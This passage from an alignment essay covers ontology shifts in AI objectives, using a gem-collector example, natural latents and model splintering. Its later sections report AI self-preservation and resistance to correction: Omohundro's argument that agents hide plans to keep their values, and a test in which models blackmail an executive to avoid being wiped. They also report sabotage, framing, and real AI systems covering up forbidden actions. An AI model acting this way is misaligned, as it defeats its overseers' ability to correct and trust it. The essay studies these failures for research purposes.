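De Blanc also reports that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true of states in the old model, but not of the middle position in the new model. The old model has no separate state for that position, so it has only a 28% chance of coming back as itself and otherwise nearly always comes back as one of its neighbours.

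He describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for this type of model, and it takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the models are continuous. In practice, he expects that a programmer would specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on. That would work only if the family included the ontology the agent eventually adopts.

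Even without these limits, the map would depend only on what the models predict. The collector from earlier valued a gem at 9.9 before she discovered that some gems are synthetic. If an agent buys gems for her and its sensors can't distinguish natural gems from synthetic ones, the best map matches both kinds with "a gem" and gives both a utility of 9.9. It would do this whether she wanted gems for their sparkle or for their origin, because neither model contains her reasons.

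### The pointers problem

De Blanc starts with a utility function that a programmer has already written in a model they understand. But an AI that is supposed to pursue what people value has to start with the models in people's heads. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, describes the resulting difficulty in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*.

Wentworth considers a person who maximises expected utility. Most of the things she cares about, such as other people's happiness, are latent variables, which her model uses to explain what she observes but which she can't observe directly. She wants other people to actually be happy, not just look happy to her. But "happy people" is a concept in her model, and such a concept may match nothing in the world. For example, she might value the happiness of ghosts. An AI can't make ghosts happy, and it's unclear what would satisfy that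 value.

An AI that plans with her model therefore inherits her mistakes about how the world works, but if it plans with a better model of its own, the variables her utility depends on may not exist in that model. The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, or in another model, her variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks many of them correspond to something. An alien with a very different model could still notice that trees resemble one another and that examining one gives information about the rest.

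This problem also affects attempts to learn people's values by asking them. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of them, a massacre is taking place in a remote country. She ranks those worlds low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise she doesn't notice the massacre. The AI may conclude that she objects to massacres only when they appear in the news.

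Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem. She can't work out everything an action would lead to, her model may predict the results wrongly, and some actions may not fit her model at all. Wentworth's example of the last difficulty is asking premodern people about genetic engineering.

Observing her choices won't reveal everything either. They depend on her estimates, so they can't show how she would value things she is mistaken about. They also can't show how much she values the happiness of people her actions will never affect.

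### When a variable is sure to have a counterpart

Wentworth later worked with David Lorell on the question of when one model's variables have counterparts in another. Their result, from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. It assumes that

- Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and
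- each agent's latent variable explains the whole connection between the observations, so that someone who knows its value learns nothing more about $X_2$ from $X_1$. This condition is called mediation.

Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this exactly when her variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine its value on their own. They call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

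In a container of gas at equilibrium, for example, measuring any moderately large region gives the temperature very precisely, so the temperature satisfies redundancy. Someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of another far away, so the temperature also satisfies mediation.

Redundancy is sufficient because anything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine is information they share, and Bob's variable contains all the information they share. It is necessary because Bob might use $X_1$ as his variable, which is allowed because seeing $X_1$ again tells someone who already knows it nothing new about $X_2$. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if $X_1$ determines it. The same argument applies to $X_2$.

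The theorem also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips and notes which side came up more often in each. Once the bias is known, the batches are independent. The majority side is nearly always the same in both, so it nearly satisfies redundancy. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for the result of a fair coin toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

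This result can help de Blanc's temperature agent. Suppose its quantum and classical models make the same predictions about the readings of two distant thermometers, and some variable in the quantum model fully explains why the readings agree. That variable determines the temperature, at least approximately, so the agent can keep its objective even if the quantum model contains no atoms.

The theorem doesn't settle the collector's case. Suppose her agent can test two chips from a stone. In its old model, either chip shows whether the stone is a gem or glass, and the chips are otherwise independent, so "gem" is a natural latent. The agent then discovers that both chips contain the same trace impurities, which reveal whether the stone came from the ground or from a factory. The old model didn't predict this match, so the theorem applies only to the chips' other properties, on which the two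 models still agree. It guarantees that the agent can still identify gems using the new model, but these include both natural and synthetic gems, and the collector may want only the natural ones.

Other definitions of translation also leave open what the agent should pursue. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a translation between two ontologies as a linear function that turns one ontology's description of a situation into the other's. For gems, the function could add the numbers of natural and synthetic gems. This would give the correct number of gems in the old sense, but it would not determine whether the agent should still pursue that number.

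Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ share some feature that each reveals with certainty and are otherwise independent. It is unclear how many of the concepts people care about come close to meeting this condition. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a critical essay from June 2026, argues that the literature has too few examples that precisely connect the mathematics to particular concepts.

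### Model splintering

The researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases in which one concept in a coarse model breaks into several in a finer one. *Technical model refinement formalism*, an early version of his theory, defines a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. For the collector's gems, the features might include how much a stone sparkles and where it formed. Nearly every gem in the environments she knew had formed underground, so "buy what sparkles like a gem" and "buy gems that formed underground" were almost the same instruction. The two instructions differ once factories produce gems in large numbers.

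Splintering can begin in two ways. An agent may encounter situations unlike those it learned from, for example, when a new factory opens. Or it may update its model while its surroundings stay the same, for example, when it learns that some gems in its usual shop have always been synthetic.

Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation as a response. The agent looks for ways of extending the old concept that fit its old data, then chooses among them deliberately instead of following whichever one it happened to learn. In CoinRun, the candidates would include "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level", and the agent would still have to find out which one its designers wanted.

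### Three policies for a split concept

Suppose the collector gives her agent a budget of 100. A natural gem costs 10 and a synthetic one costs 1. In the past, 99% of her gems were natural. If she cares about origin, a natural gem is worth 10 to her and a synthetic one is worth nothing. If she cares only about sparkle, either kind is worth 9.9. Both possibilities fit the old average value of 9.9 per gem.

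The agent could give both kinds of gem the old value, give more value to the kind that was more common in the past, or stay uncertain and ask. The table shows the results, assuming that each additional gem is worth as much as the first and that the uncertain agent considers the two possibilities equally likely.

| Policy | What the agent buys | Worth if she cares about origin | Worth if she cares about sparkle |
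|---|---|---|---|
| Old value for both | 100 synthetic | 0 | 990 |
| Weight by past frequency | 10 natural | 100 | 99 |
| Stay uncertain, without asking | 100 synthetic | 0 | 990 |
| Stay uncertain and ask, at a cost of 5 | 9 natural or 95 synthetic, depending on her answer | 90 | 940.5 |

Giving both kinds the old value is often sensible, because most new distinctions don't matter. People who buy chairs don't care which isotopes of carbon are in the wood. An agent that doubted its objective after every discovery would get little done. But the policy is dangerous when one kind is much cheaper. The agent will then spend everything on that kind, leaving the collector with a hundred worthless stones if she cares about origin. This can happen even if the cheaper kind was so rare in the past that it hardly affected the old value.

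The agent can weight by past frequency, making each kind of gem's value proportional to how common it was. To keep the old average of 9.9, it must value a natural gem at about 10 and a synthetic one at about 0.1, so it buys natural gems. This keeps it close to the cases in which its objective worked well, but a rare kind of gem isn't necessarily worthless. If the collector cares only about sparkle, she gets gems worth 99 when she could have had gems worth 990.

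The result also depends on how finely the agent divides the gems. Suppose it learns that the natural gems came from 99 different mines, each of which supplied 1% of all her gems. There are now 100 equally common kinds, so each, including synthetic gems, gets a value of 9.9, and the agent switches to buying synthetic gems. The Laplace rule, which gives every state an equal probability, has the same defect.

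Uncertainty alone doesn't make the agent cautious. If it considers the two possibilities equally likely, a hundred synthetic gems have an expected worth of 495, compared with 99.5 for ten natural ones, so it buys synthetic gems. It would do the same at any probability of "sparkle" above about 10%, because synthetic gems are so cheap. If it can't ask, it could plan for the worst case and buy natural gems, which are worth about 100 either way, but it would give up an even chance of 990.

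More extreme possibilities make this worse. Natural gems might be worth nothing and synthetic ones 990 each, which also fits the old average. If the agent gives this a probability of only 1%, it adds 990 to the expected worth of a hundred synthetic gems. To keep the most extreme possibility from determining its choices, the agent needs a further reason to exclude it or treat it as very unlikely.

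Asking solves the problem if the collector can answer. With even odds, the agent can spend up to 9 of its budget of 100 on the question and still do at least as well, on average, as without asking. But it can't ask about everything, because twenty yes-or-no distinctions define more than a million kinds of object, and a new theory of matter introduces far more than twenty. Before it asks, the agent has to judge which distinctions might matter to the collector, which already requires some idea of what she values.

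If the collector has never thought about synthetic gems, then on Shafer's view she will construct an answer when asked, and it may depend on how the agent explains the difference. She may answer differently if told the gems are "identical to natural gems under a microscope" than if told they were "made in a factory last week". If she can't understand a discovery at all, the agent has to translate the question into her terms first, which is the pointers problem again.

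### An agent's reasons to resist correction

Even if the collector knows what she wants, her agent may not let her correct its values. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that AI agents will try to preserve their utility functions. Suppose the agent values both kinds of gem at 9.9 each and plans to buy a hundred synthetic ones. The collector wants to change the value of synthetic gems to 0. By its current values, the agent expects a utility of 990 if it prevents the change but only 99 if it allows the change, because it would then buy ten natural gems instead. It therefore has a reason to hide its plans or to buy the synthetic gems before she notices.

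This assumes that the agent judges the future by its current utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) also considers agents that judge the future by whatever utility function they will have then. Such an agent has no reason to protect the value of 9.9, but it also has no reason to care about gems. If it can change its utility function, it does best by adopting one that gives every outcome the highest possible score.

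An agent that is uncertain about what the collector wants has a better reason to listen, because it treats her answer as information about an objective it already has. But this reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident. If it gives "sparkle" a probability $q$ above about 10%, it will buy synthetic gems unless she corrects it, so consulting her is worth $100(1-q)$. This is 50 when $q$ is 0.5 and only 1 when $q$ is 0.99. A very confident agent may therefore decide that consulting her isn't worth the delay. It may also be confidently wrong, if what she wants isn't among the possibilities it is considering.

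Some language models have reasoned in the way Omohundro predicted. In one fictional test scenario, a company is about to wipe an AI agent whose stated goal is to serve American interests, and the agent has discovered that the man in charge is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail him often reasoned that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". The goal came from the model's instructions, and the model's concepts never changed. But an agent whose objective became wrong when its world model was refined could use the same reasoning to justify acting against anyone who tried to correct that objective.

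### Whether trained values carry over

The blackmail scenario comes from a set of tests that Anthropic uses to study whether alignment training carries over to situations it didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on different data. They measured how often each version misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

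| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 3% |
| Examples of advising users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice data differed most from the tests, because in it a user had the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, whereas in the tests Claude itself had to act. Training on just 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of advice data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the tests. It also improved Claude's behaviour in a separate, broader set of audits, which training on the similar scenarios did not.

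The content of the advice mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

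Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only showing examples of it. The most useful thing for the collector's agent to know was likewise why she valued gems, which the figure of 9.9 didn't include. If developers can train a model to learn reasons as well as verdicts, it may be able to rely on those reasons when a concept splits. But Kutasov and colleagues tested only whether the model behaved well in new scenarios, and they can't rule out failures in scenarios they didn't test.

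Other work from 2026 gives reasons for both optimism and concern. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers could already measure these problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out the plans of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey is concerned that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and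 tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

However, these tests put the models in new situations without giving them a new ontology. The models already had the concepts of blackmail, fraud and sabotage, and only had to apply them in new circumstances. An agent with a new ontology may have to reinterpret its objective even in familiar circumstances. The collector's agent could buy gems correctly in a country it had never visited, then go wrong in its usual shop after learning that some of the stones came from a factory. Success in one kind of test is therefore only weak evidence of success in the other.

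Unlike de Blanc's agent, language models learn most human concepts from text before developers train them to behave in particular ways, so a model asked to buy gems has already learned that synthetic ones exist. This should reduce the problem for distinctions that people have already written about, but it doesn't help with distinctions that an AI discovers itself, which will become more common as AI systems do more original science.

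CoinRun comes closer to a test of refinement, because a single objective split into two, but the agents could see the coin from the beginning. A direct test would keep the situation fixed and change the model. Researchers could train an agent whose world model lacks some distinction, then give it data that requires the distinction, but no further information about its objective. They could then return the agent to its original environment, make the previously rare kind cheap, and see whether the agent buys it, avoids it or asks. Comparing this agent with one that had the distinction throughout training would show how much of its behaviour was due to the refinement.
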